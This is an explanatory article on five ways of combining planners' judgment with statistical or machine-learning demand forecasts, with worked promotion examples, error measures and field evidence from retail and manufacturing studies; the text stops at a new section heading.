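# Five Ways to Combine Human Judgment with Algorithmic Forecasts

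## What is being combined, and the five methods in outline

Combining human judgment with algorithmic forecasts means making one forecast of a future quantity from a number that a computer model calculates from recorded data and a number, or part of one, that a person supplies. The quantity might be hospital admissions or electricity load, but much of the research concerns demand planning, which is forecasting how much of each product customers will buy so that a firm can make, order and ship it. Retailers are convenient to study because they forecast thousands of products every week and soon learn how accurate those forecasts were.

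Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, sort the established methods into five types. A planner can adjust the model's forecast by hand. A statistical rule can correct the planner's own forecast using the errors in earlier ones. A firm can average the two forecasts. The planner can supply an input to the model. Or the model can learn from earlier judgments how much weight to give the next one. Other reviewers had made earlier lists, but this one has the advantage of being based on practical matters, such as what the planner has to do. A US patent application, *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), reprints the article's text, equations and tables.

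This literature goes by several names. Arvan, Fahimnia and colleagues (2019) use the term "integrating forecasting" in *Integrating human judgement into quantitative forecasting methods*, and a more recent review is titled *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*.

### Why use both

Brau and colleagues divide forecasting into four jobs: finding the systematic patterns in past data (the level, the trend, the season), separating them from noise, working out how stable they are and so how far to project them, and accounting for whatever will be different this time, such as a promotion or a pandemic. They argue that models do the first three jobs better and people do the last one better.

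The argument for models is largely that they treat the same data the same way every time, which people do not. *Human judgment*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, describes research showing that forecasters rely too heavily on the latest observations, see trends in series that move at random, and prefer forecasts that look like the history. For example, if weekly sales fluctuate around 100 with no pattern, the best forecast is 100 for every week, even though a flat line looks wrong beside a jagged sales chart. A planner who forecasts 94, 107 and 99 instead will have a more realistic-looking forecast that is, on average, less accurate.

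The reason to include human judgment is that people may have *private information*, which is anything with predictive value that they know and the model does not use. A salesperson may have heard that a customer is about to close a plant, or a store manager may know that the council will dig up the road outside in March.

Whether information is private depends on the model. A coming promotion is private information until somebody adds the promotion calendar to the model. Planners have long defended their adjustments by saying that the software leaves promotions out, but the *Human judgment* chapter calls arguments of this kind increasingly outdated, since good statistical models of promotions exist. Knowledge that is hard to write down as a variable, such as a customer's mood in a meeting, stays private for longer. The chapter also says that people can be good at spotting interactions, where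 the effect of one variable depends on another. Ten variables have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, which are a lot to estimate in one regression, and someone who knows the business may be able to pick out the few worth including.

None of this guarantees that the person's forecast will be good. Someone can be right that an event is coming and badly wrong about its size. Some people also have reasons to get the number wrong deliberately. A salesperson whose target depends on the forecast, for example, benefits from forecasting low, a practice called sandbagging. Whether judgment helps therefore has to be checked case by case. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, reviewed 288 sources and concluded that neither approach is better everywhere, and that the better choice depends on factors such as the amount and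 quality of the data. This is not a strong conclusion, but it is enough to make combining worth trying, because two forecasts that err for different reasons may together contain more information than either does alone.

It leaves open how to combine them. Brau and colleagues borrow a remark from Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Chess is only an analogy, and the evidence has to come from forecasting, including the experiment and field study they ran. But the remark is right to emphasize process. Two firms can have the same model and equally well-informed planners and still produce forecasts of quite different quality, because one of them combines the two sources badly.

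### Four quantities and an example

Four letters are enough to describe all of the methods.

- **S**, the model forecast, is the number that a statistical or machine-learning system produces from recorded data, before anyone changes it.
- **J**, the judgmental forecast, is a person's own forecast of the whole quantity. It is independent if the person made it without seeing S.
- **D**, the adjustment, is the amount that a person adds to the model forecast or takes from it. In one line, D = J − S.
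- **A**, the outcome, is what actually happened. The error of a forecast is its distance from A.

Suppose a shop occasionally puts a product on promotion. The model has no data on promotions, and it forecast 100 units in each of the last four promotion weeks. The planner, who knew about the promotions, forecast more each time.

| Promotion week | Model forecast (S) | Planner's forecast (J) | Adjustment (D) | Sales (A) |
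|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 115 |
| 2 | 100 | 140 | +40 | 130 |
| 3 | 100 | 140 | +40 | 120 |
| 4 | 100 | 160 | +60 | 135 |
| Next | 100 | 160 | +60 | not yet known |

In all four weeks, the model's forecast was too low and the planner's was too high. For the coming promotion, the model's forecast is again 100 and the planner's is 160. How many units should the shop plan for?

The example makes a large simplification by assuming that the planner gives the same figure whether or not the model's is on the screen. Real planners who see the model's 100 first tend to stay close to it, and Brau and colleagues cite evidence from the forecasting researcher Robert Fildes that people adjust too little for this reason. The simplification allows the same five rows to be used for every method, so any difference in the answers comes from the calculation and not from a change in the planner's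 figure.

The example also simplifies by treating sales as demand, which is safe only if the shop did not run out of stock. It uses just four promotions, far too few to estimate anything reliably. In their field study, Brau and colleagues fitted their regressions to ten weeks of data before making the first forecast.

### Measuring whether a forecast was any good

Over the four promotion weeks, S missed by 15, 30, 20 and 35 units, a mean absolute error of 25, and J missed by 5, 10, 20 and 25, a mean of 15. These figures are easy to understand but useless for comparing products, because an error of 15 units is serious for a product that sells 20 a week and trivial for one that sells 5,000.

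**Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE)** gets round this by dividing each error by that week's sales before averaging. For the model's first week, the calculation is 15 ÷ 115 = 13.0%. Over all four weeks, the MAPE is 19.7% for S and 11.8% for J. Retailers and their managers like percentages, but the measure has drawbacks. It is undefined when sales are zero, which happens constantly with slow-moving products. It also penalises forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. A forecast of 100 against sales of 50 gives an error of 100%, while a forecast of 50 against sales of 100 gives an error of 50%, so a planner whose bonus depends on MAPE has a reason to forecast low.

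**Mean absolute scaled error (MASE)** divides the forecast's mean absolute error by a steadier quantity, which is the average error from predicting that each week's sales would equal the previous week's, measured on the earlier data used to fit the model. Lower values are better. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2005) showed that the popular alternatives fail in ordinary situations and proposed MASE as the standard measure for comparisons across many series. Suppose the shop's sales moved by 10 units on average from one week to the next in the period before the first promotion. Then the MASE of the model forecast is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5, and that of the planner's forecast is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5.

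Both MASE scores, 2.5 and 1.5, are high because the numerator comes from promotion weeks, which are harder to forecast than the ordinary weeks used for the denominator. A score above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the naive forecast would have been more accurate. The two scores can still be compared with each other because they have the same denominator.

**Forecast value added** is the change in accuracy or bias that one step in the forecasting process produces. It can be calculated with any error measure. If the shop had used the planner's figures in place of the model's, the step would have reduced the mean absolute error by 25 − 15 = 10 units. A negative result would mean that the planner had made the forecast worse. To calculate this, a firm has to keep S on file after the planner has overwritten it.

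### The five methods

The table below compares the methods on the same four questions. It uses the definitions and equations of Brau and colleagues, and includes broader variants where theirs are narrower than common usage. Their name for judgment as a model input is "Input to Model-Building."

| Method | What is the person asked for? | Do they see S first? | Who sets the weight of their input? | Does that weight change with the record? |
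|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental adjustment | A change to S, or a new number to replace it | Yes | The person: the change counts in full | No |
| Quantitative correction | A forecast of the whole quantity (J) | No | A statistical rule fitted to past values of J and A | Yes, in the full version; the simplest version only updates the amount it subtracts |
| Forecast combination | A forecast of the whole quantity (J) | No, since J must be independent | Whoever designs the system, usually at one half | No if the weights are fixed; yes if the firm re-estimates them |
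| Judgment as a model input | The size of an event's effect, or a variable, a rule or a choice of model | Not necessarily | The model's design: an event's estimated effect may simply count in full | Not in that simple version; yes if the model re-estimates its coefficients |
| Integrative judgment learning | The size of an adjustment (D) | Either is possible | A regression of past outcomes on past values of S and D | Yes, every period |

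The weight on the person's figure is how far the final forecast moves when that figure moves by one unit. If the planner in the example had given 170 instead of 160, the final forecast would rise by ten units with a hand adjustment and by five with an equal average. With the methods that learn from the record, the rise would depend on how the planner's earlier figures had turned out.

Brau and colleagues use a distinction from psychology to explain why the planner may be the wrong person to decide how much news about an event should change the forecast. The distinction is between how large an effect the evidence points to and how far one should trust that evidence. Suppose an event would add 100 units to sales but has only one chance in ten of happening. If the aim is to minimise squared error, the best single forecast rises by 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, the same as for an event certain to add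 10. They claim that people attend to the 100 and neglect the one in ten. A planner with this habit can still be a valuable source of news about events.

The distinction between asking for J and asking for D follows from the same reasoning. A planner who forecasts the whole quantity must do all four of the jobs described earlier, including the three at which models are supposed to be better. Any mistakes in reading the trend are then mixed with the private information in a single number, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. If the planner has to estimate only the effect of the promotion, they can ignore trend and season. The argument is reasonable but theoretical, and their own experiment supported only part of what they predicted from it.

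Whether the person sees S depends partly on the method and partly on convenience. Averaging works because the two forecasts have different errors, so showing the planner the model's forecast first defeats the purpose. The learning method can be used even when the planner has seen S. In the field study, planners at a large retailer adjusted the machine-learning forecast as they normally would, and the researchers later fed those adjustments into a regression.

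Brau and colleagues also propose a variant called human-guided learning. The planner only flags that a promotion or other event is coming, without giving a number. The model then estimates the effect from earlier weeks with the same flag. In the example, this would discard the difference between the planner's 120 and 160, which matters only if that difference helped predict sales.

### How firms do it in practice

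Brau and colleagues cite an industry survey on how firms produce their forecasts. Of the respondents, 44.8% adjusted a model's output by hand, 23.9% averaged a judgmental forecast with a model's, and 14.9% used an automated system to correct judgmental forecasts for past bias. In total, 83.6% combined human judgment with an algorithm in some way. Another 13.4% used judgment alone, and 3% used statistical models alone.

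The article attributes the figures to a "recent" research report by the Association for Supply Chain Management, a trade body, with respondents from over 240 firms, but gives no year. The report most likely came from a project by Aloysius and Siemsen, who co-wrote the article. According to Walton College's *Research presented to Association for Supply Chain Management board* (2019), the association chose their proposal for funding in 2017. By October 2019 they had presented findings on forecasting practices to its corporate advisory board, but the report had not yet been published. The researchers, sponsor and subject match, so this is probably the same survey, though not certainly. If so, the answers date from between 2017 and 2019.

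The survey covered "over 240 firms", but it is unclear how many answers the percentages are based on. Sixty-seven answers, split 30, 16, 10, 9 and 2, would produce all five figures exactly. So would 268 answers, but no total from 241 to 267 would. The survey may have had 268 respondents, or only some of its respondents may have answered this question. If there were 67 answers, the 3% who relied on models alone would be two people.

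There are other reasons to be cautious about the smaller figures. The survey has no numbers for judgment as a model input or for integrative judgment learning, so it cannot show that these are rare. And according to the article, practitioners rarely use forecast combination, which is hard to reconcile with 23.9%. One possible explanation is that respondents used the word loosely. A manager who looks at the model's forecast of 100, thinks of 160 and settles on 130 may well report averaging, although the 160 was not independent of the 100 and the manager was adjusting the forecast by hand. Even with a fair amount of such confusion, the survey's broad findings would still hold: mixing is normal, and adjustment is the most common way to do it.

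Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against Your Better Judgment?*, surveyed 149 forecasters and conducted four case studies. They report that most organisations use judgment at some stage of forecasting, and that many would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles such as limiting their adjustments of quantitative forecasts.

Better models do not seem to have removed people's wish to be involved in decisions. SupplyChainBrain's *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions* reports a 2026 survey by RELEX Solutions, a vendor of planning software, in which 54% of respondents preferred AI to make recommendations and people to take the final decision. Only 10% would trust AI to make supply chain decisions entirely on its own. The questions covered supply chain decisions in general, and a vendor's survey deserves some caution. Research by Finnegan McKinley, Brau, Aloysius and Adriana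 Rossiter Hofer offers more direct evidence on forecasts, drawing on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. According to Walton College's summary, *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, managers react more strongly to errors when the forecast comes from an AI system, and make larger adjustments when it performs poorly.

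## Adjusting the model's forecast by hand

In judgmental adjustment, a careful planner goes through five steps:

1. Read S and find out what data the model used. Otherwise it is easy to add the effect of a promotion that the model has already counted.
2. Check for private information. If there is none, leave S alone.
3. Estimate how much difference the information will make, preferably by looking at what happened in similar cases.
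4. Enter the adjustment, D. The final forecast is S + D.
5. Record the reason, and keep the original S on file.

Planners most need discipline in step 2. *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, advises people to adjust a forecast only when they have important information that the model lacks, not to fix a pattern they think it has missed.

The method assumes that the planner has private information and can judge how large its effect will be. If either assumption is false, the calculation does not protect the firm, because it includes the full adjustment. In the promotion example, the planner adds 60 to the model's 100 and the shop plans for 160.

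An adjustment makes the forecast more accurate if, and only if, it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the gap between S and A. If sales turn out to be 130, the gap is 30, so any increase of less than 60 brings the forecast closer. An increase of exactly 60 leaves it 30 too high instead of 30 too low.

The planner's earlier adjustments were all too large, but they reduced the error in three of the four weeks. In week 3, the planner added 40 when the gap was only 20, so the error stayed the same. The coming +60 is riskier because it will help only if sales exceed 130, which happened in one of the four earlier promotions. The planner may have good reasons to expect a bigger promotion this time, but the method includes no check on them.

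### Evidence from four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts from a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. It compares the software's forecasts and the planners' adjusted forecasts with actual sales. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

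An earlier working paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), has more detailed figures, though some may differ from the published ones. It covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products, made one month ahead for the manufacturers and one week ahead for the retailer. The food company's planners changed 92% of their forecasts, and those at the other two manufacturers changed just over 60%. The retailer's planners changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

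The table shows the MAPE before and after adjustment, along with the median error, which a few very large errors cannot distort. The means exclude the most extreme 2% of values.

| Adjusted forecasts | Number | MAPE before | MAPE after | Median error before | Median error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
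| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

At the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error but increased the mean error. The typical upward adjustment improved the forecast somewhat, but a minority were so bad that they outweighed the gains.

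In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a plainer account of the research, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) put the manufacturers' overall gain at 3.6 percentage points of MAPE. The table implies the same overall gain, with 10.5 points lost on the forecasts that planners raised and 20.3 points gained on those they lowered. Fildes and Goodwin added that banning upward adjustments would have raised the gain to more than 20 points, but that figure seems to apply only to the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the gain would have been about 9 points, still two and a half times what the manufacturers achieved.

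MAPE penalizes forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low, which probably exaggerates the contrast. The share of adjustments in the wrong direction doesn't have this problem. Upward adjustments still did worse on that measure, but at the manufacturers the difference was only 34% against 28% for downward adjustments.

The size of an adjustment also mattered. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size, reasoning that planners make big changes only when they trust their information. At the manufacturers, 74% of large upward adjustments went in the right direction, compared with 55% of small ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Small upward adjustments therefore did not add much information.

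At the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments made in the period after a wrong-direction one were also in the wrong direction. For upward adjustments the figure was 43%. These repeated errors suggest that the planners weren't just wrong about the week or month of an event, because a correct adjustment should then usually have followed a mistaken one.

The retailer's results look terrible partly because its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling this a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a planner who raises a forecast from 500 to 550 to allow for high demand. If 500 units then sell, the 550 counts as a 10% error, even though it may have been a sensible amount to stock. The retailer still had a problem, because other managers could easily mistake the 550 for expected sales, and nobody had worked out how much extra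 stock was worth paying for.

Its software was also poor. On average, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than using the software's forecast. A planner has good reason to distrust such a system, even if the planner's adjustments make its forecasts less accurate.

### Giving the adjustments less weight

The researchers then tested whether a formula could reduce these errors. One formula halved every adjustment, so a change of +60 became +30. It was based on an earlier proposal to average a manager's forecast with a model's. But these planners had already seen S, so the two forecasts were not independent and the rule only shrank their adjustments.

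The other approach used regression to estimate from past data how much weight to give S and D. They fitted it separately to upward and downward adjustments, using about 80% of the data, and tested it on the rest. At the manufacturers, the estimated weight was only 0.45 for upward adjustments but 0.99, or almost full weight, for downward ones. At the retailer, the weights were 0.27 and 0.62.

This table gives the MAPE on the test data.

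| Adjusted forecasts | Model alone | Full adjustment | Half the adjustment | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Giving the planners' upward adjustments half weight was more accurate than applying them in full, but less accurate than ignoring them. Giving downward adjustments half weight generally lost useful information. The regression was more accurate than the planners in all four rows, although for the manufacturers' upward adjustments it was only about as accurate as the model's original forecast.

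The 49.3% is puzzling because, for any single forecast, halving the adjustment cannot produce a larger error than the average of the errors with and without it. If all the figures in that row covered the same forecasts, the result could be no higher than 41.2%. The researchers may have removed different extreme values for different methods, or there may be a mistake. Half weight slightly reduced the median error for the same group, from 18.3% to 16.9%, but Fildes and colleagues attribute this to just one of the three manufacturers. The evidence against half weight for downward adjustments is therefore weaker than the table suggests, though the regression weight of 0.99 also counts against it.

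A firm needs a record of the reasons for its adjustments to understand why a particular one went wrong, because a formula can't explain that. The four companies had very few useful records. Three had software with a place for notes, but the planners could not use their notes to explain past adjustments to the researchers. In a separate survey, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons.

### Six sets of data

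Four companies might be unusual, so in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones typically helped, particularly when large.

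Results vary widely around the average of "just over half". Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite an earlier version of the results in which the figure for improved accuracy ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. These are most likely shares of products. If so, a firm at the bottom of the range should probably stop most adjustments, but one at the top would lose a great deal by doing so.

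Fildes and colleagues also found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. This finding is more damaging, because such information is supposed to be the reason for adjusting. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mentioned a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism as possible reasons for adjusting.

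The planners may still have known something useful. A planner may know about a customer's order and also react to last month's error, and the final number mixes the two. The researchers had some success in separating them afterwards with a debiasing procedure, which corrected the adjusted forecasts statistically and improved performance. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), a shorter article on the six datasets, also called for better organisational processes and forecasting software.

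Adjustments can be judged by their effect on profit as well as on accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where an algorithm used forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. Allowing merchants to override the forecasts raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. This is some of the best evidence for adjustment, because it comes from an experiment and measures what the firm ultimately cares about. However, the experiment covered only one company, and spare-parts merchants may know unusually useful things, such as which machines their customers own.

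### Why people adjust badly

**Anchoring** means staying too close to a number one has just seen, in this case S. There are signs of this in the four companies, where 39.5% of the manufacturers' adjustments went in the right direction but fell short, while 28.9% overshot. Anchoring therefore mostly makes good adjustments less valuable than they could be. It is not universal, however. Fildes and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which people largely ignored the statistical forecast when estimating the effect of promotions.

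**Seeing patterns in noise** does more harm, because it leads people to change forecasts that were fine. Sales go up and down partly by chance, but people looking at a sales chart in a forecasting meeting can easily find reasons for these movements afterwards. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story from the day in 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. US Treasury bond prices rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News explained both movements by the capture.

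It is hard to talk people out of making unnecessary adjustments. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept making them even though the screen showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that an illusion of control may contribute. Because adjusting forecasts takes effort and feels like a skill, people may come to believe they can predict random movements.

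**Reacting to the last error** is a case of the same mistake. Suppose the model forecasts 100, and sales are 120 for no lasting reason. A planner who adds 20 to the next forecast is correcting for something that has already passed. Many models also adjust for recent errors automatically, in which case the planner is correcting for the same error a second time.

But the last movement sometimes does contain information. In the four companies, adjustments helped most when they went in the same direction as the latest change in sales. These adjustments cut the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall, while adjustments against the latest change made little difference. The researchers guessed that the event behind the adjustment had already begun to affect sales. If a customer has started to run down its stock, for example, last month's fall is a sign of what will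 happen next month. The planner needs to know why sales moved, which can't be learned from the size of the error alone.

Optimism is the usual explanation for bad upward adjustments. Planners often hear about a promotion from colleagues in sales and marketing, who designed it and want it to succeed. These colleagues have less reason to exaggerate bad news, and planners seem to be more realistic about it.

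But an upward bias can also come from caution. Fahimnia and colleagues studied the effect of a firm's service-level target, the probability of having enough stock to meet demand. This target should affect how much stock a firm holds but not its sales forecast. In earlier experiments, however, high targets led people to forecast higher demand, even when researchers told them to predict the most likely demand and rewarded them for accuracy. In a new experiment with 313 participants, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, this tendency was stronger during promotions. The researchers expected people to be more restrained with perishable products, which go to waste if unsold, but found no compelling evidence of that.

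Knowing which explanation is right would help in choosing a remedy. An optimistic planner needs evidence from earlier promotions, while a cautious one needs somewhere else to enter the extra stock. At the retailer in the four-company study, caution was at least as much of a problem as optimism, so its figures are poor evidence of optimism.

People sometimes overestimate the effect of promotions and sometimes underestimate it. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study by Trapero and others of a manufacturer whose adjustments for promotions were often too large. But in experiments by De Baets and Harvey, people's forecasts were too low for promotions and too high for normal periods. Anchoring could explain the experimental result if people start from a typical week and don't adjust far enough in either direction.

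More information can make forecasts less accurate. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal examined what happens when planners receive information of unknown predictive value from other departments, in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*. They were concerned that it might distract planners from the average effect of earlier promotions. Fahimnia and colleagues report that such information did reduce accuracy in this research. In the shop example, sales exceeded the model's forecast by an average of 25 units in the four promotion weeks. That average is an obvious starting point for adjusting the forecast for the fifth promotion, but a planner who has just left an enthusiastic meeting about the new window display may not use it.

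*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with three versions of a forecasting program, which revealed different amounts about how the algorithm built its forecast. Showing users the forecast's components reduced harmful adjustments, but letting them adjust the components themselves increased them and led to the worst adjustments overall. Users were most satisfied with the version that showed no components, so a firm that asks its planners which software they prefer may well choose the wrong one.

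Having a manager approve the changes is not a reliable solution either. In experiments by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), supervisors chose between an AI system's forecast and a planner's revision of it. Although the researchers told them how likely revisions were to improve the forecast overall, the supervisors were still too optimistic and tended to anchor on the average.

### Adjusting forecasts from AI systems

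Most of the four companies' forecasts came from simple methods that used only past sales. Modern systems can also use promotion plans, prices and customers' own forecasts, which leaves less information for planners to add, though they won't necessarily adjust the forecasts less.

In the 2026 research by McKinley, Brau and Aloysius mentioned earlier, calling a system AI had no significant effect by itself on how much people adjusted its forecasts in the laboratory. But when the system performed badly, people made larger adjustments than they did for an equally bad forecast from a conventional model. At the multinational retailer, planners made larger adjustments to AI forecasts in general, and bad performance again amplified their reaction.

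The laboratory result is easier to interpret, because the retailer was replacing its old model with an AI system and its planners might have been suspicious of any replacement. In an interview published by Walton College, Aloysius explained the stronger reaction by saying that people expect more from AI systems, which they know have a lot of data and complicated algorithms, and so are more disappointed when the forecasts are bad. Encouragingly, the planners made smaller adjustments as the system improved. But these findings concern only the size of the adjustments, and a larger adjustment may be right when the forecast is bad.

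Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, measured accuracy directly. They ran a field experiment at a multinational consumer goods company that supplied a large online retailer in China. Its machine-learning system forecast weekly demand for 1,888 products in a process with six steps. The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three levels of human involvement for 50 weeks:

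- For 873 products, nobody intervened.
- For 746 products, forecasters could intervene in the two main steps. In one they could revise the customer's expected share of demand, and in the other the balance between the supplier's own forecast and the customer's.
- For 269 products, forecasters took part in all six steps. The researchers limited the size of this group because of the extra work.

The 15 forecasters each had more than four years of experience in online retail and specialised in particular types of product. They could consider promotions, stock levels and discussions with other departments. They did more than adjust finished forecasts, since some of their changes affected earlier calculations.

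The researchers then compared errors for new products, launched less than six months earlier, and established ones. The figures below are errors relative to actual demand, so 0.50 means an error of half of demand. (The article labels them as percentages, but an average error of half of one percent would be incredible for weekly sales of individual products.)

| Products and forecast horizon | No intervention | Two steps | All six steps |
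|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Full involvement roughly doubled the error for new products and halved it for established products forecast 13 weeks ahead. For established products forecast two weeks ahead, limited involvement was best.

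The result for new products is surprising, because models have the least data on these products and one might expect human experience to be most valuable there. Revilla and colleagues argue that people also need history to tell a real change from noise, while a machine-learning system can learn from sales of related products. For established products, they think forecasters can recognise long-term patterns and unusual circumstances. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested only the level of involvement, so it cannot confirm them.

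There are also reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. About 27% of the products were new, so if they were spread evenly, only around 70 new products received full human involvement. The experiment lasted 50 weeks, but the analysis used only the final week. The experiment ended in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting shopping and supply, which might have made forecasters unusually helpful or unusually confused. The experiment is good evidence that the value of human involvement varies between tasks, but weaker evidence about which tasks suit people best.

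### Economic forecasts, and language models as adjusters

Adjustment has a better reputation in macroeconomic forecasting. Economists often raise or lower a statistical model's forecasts when they know about something the equations leave out. For example, they might raise the forecast for consumer spending in the months before a tax change. In their 2006 working paper, Fildes and colleagues cite studies by McNees, Turner and Donihue, published between 1990 and 1993, as substantial evidence that experts can make such forecasts more accurate by adjusting for special events and other changes missing from the model.

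Time may explain part of the difference. A team of economists can spend days discussing a few important numbers, such as growth and inflation, while the retailer in the four-company study had four forecasters producing more than 26,000 forecasts each week. Economists may also have better information about the events they adjust for, since governments usually announce tax changes in advance and publish estimates of their effects. If these explanations are right, a demand planner could get closer to the economists' results by adjusting fewer forecasts and spending longer on each.

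A language model could also make the adjustment. It would not tire partway through the 26,000 forecasts, and it has no sales target to meet. Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru compared language models with human experts in retail forecasting, in normal and promotional periods. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, summarising the results in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the language models did not consistently beat the experts and that advanced statistical forecasts did not consistently improve the accuracy of either.

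That research dates from 2023, and language models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to how current ones would perform. The second finding may hold for longer. A good statistical forecast is useful only if the adjuster, human or model, can tell when not to change it. A language model also needs private information as much as a planner does. If it sees only the sales history, it has the same information a statistical model could use. Access to customers' emails and sales-meeting notes might let it find relevant news that no planner has time to read.

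## Correcting a person's forecasts for their past errors

Quantitative correction applies a statistical rule to the planner's own forecast, J. The standard version does not use S, but it needs a record of past forecasts and some reason to think the planner will keep making the same mistakes.

Fildes and colleagues cite research on 13 large manufacturers whose judgmental forecasts were generally biased and made poor use of the available information. Many of the forecasters worked under incentives that penalised errors in one direction more than the other. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, so a firm has to measure it from its own records. In one US survey, 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast low, while a UK survey found no preference either way.

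### Three kinds of error

The usual correction comes from the econometrician Henri Theil, who in 1966 split the mean squared error (MSE) of a set of forecasts into three parts. MSE is the average of the squared errors, so a miss of 20 units counts four times as much as a miss of 10. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, gives the formula, which in the notation used here is:

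MSE = (m_J − m_A)² + (s_J − r × s_A)² + (1 − r²) × s_A²

Here m_J and m_A are the averages of the forecasts and the outcomes, s_J and s_A are their standard deviations (a measure of how much they vary), and r is the correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes.

The first term is the mean bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low on average. The second is the regression bias, which arises when forecasts vary more or less than their correlation with the outcomes justifies. Their standard deviation should be r × s_A. If forecasts and outcomes are uncorrelated, r is zero and the best forecast is the same number every time. Forecasts that vary too little are too high when sales are low and too low when sales are high. The third term is random error, which no straight-line correction of J can remove.

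In the promotion example, the planner's forecasts averaged 140 and sales averaged 125. The standard deviations were 14.1 and 7.9, and the correlation was 0.89. The three parts are therefore:

- mean bias: 15² = 225
- regression bias: (14.1 − 7.1)² = 50
- random error: 12.5

They add up to 287.5, the average of the squared errors 25, 100, 400 and 625. Over three quarters of that total comes from forecasting too high on average.

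### Two corrections for the next promotion

The simplest correction subtracts the average past error. The planner's forecasts have been 15 units too high on average, so the forecast of 160 becomes 145. This removes the mean bias but not the regression bias. On the four past promotions, it would have reduced the MSE from 287.5 to 62.5.

Theil's correction removes both, with a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts:

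1. Pair each past forecast with the sales that followed.
2. Find the straight line, A = a + b × J, that makes the squared errors as small as possible. Its slope, b, is the covariance of forecasts and sales divided by the variance of the forecasts: 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5.
3. Set the intercept, a, so that the line passes through the two averages: 125 − 0.5 × 140 = 55.
4. Put the new forecast into the equation: 55 + 0.5 × 160 = 135.

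On the past promotions, this would have left only the random error of 12.5.

Both rules turn the planner's average forecast of 140 into 125. They differ now because the planner is forecasting 20 units more than usual. Subtraction keeps all of the extra 20, while the regression keeps half, because sales rose by only 20 when the planner's forecast rose by 40 between the first promotion and the fourth. The planner seems to know which promotions will be bigger but to overestimate the difference.

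The regression line can differ between forecasters. If someone's forecasts are too timid, a slope above 1 spreads them further from the average. With a slope of zero, the corrected forecast is always average sales, whatever the person predicted. The regression can also include S, but it then estimates a weight for the model as well as for the planner.

The past errors have to come from comparable cases. Brau and colleagues used the simple subtraction in their laboratory experiment. The equation in *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* averages the errors from all earlier periods, including ordinary ones, but the researchers judged accuracy only in periods with a special event. If people make different errors in the two kinds of period, the average estimates neither well. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about Theil's full correction.

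### Looking for information the forecaster misused

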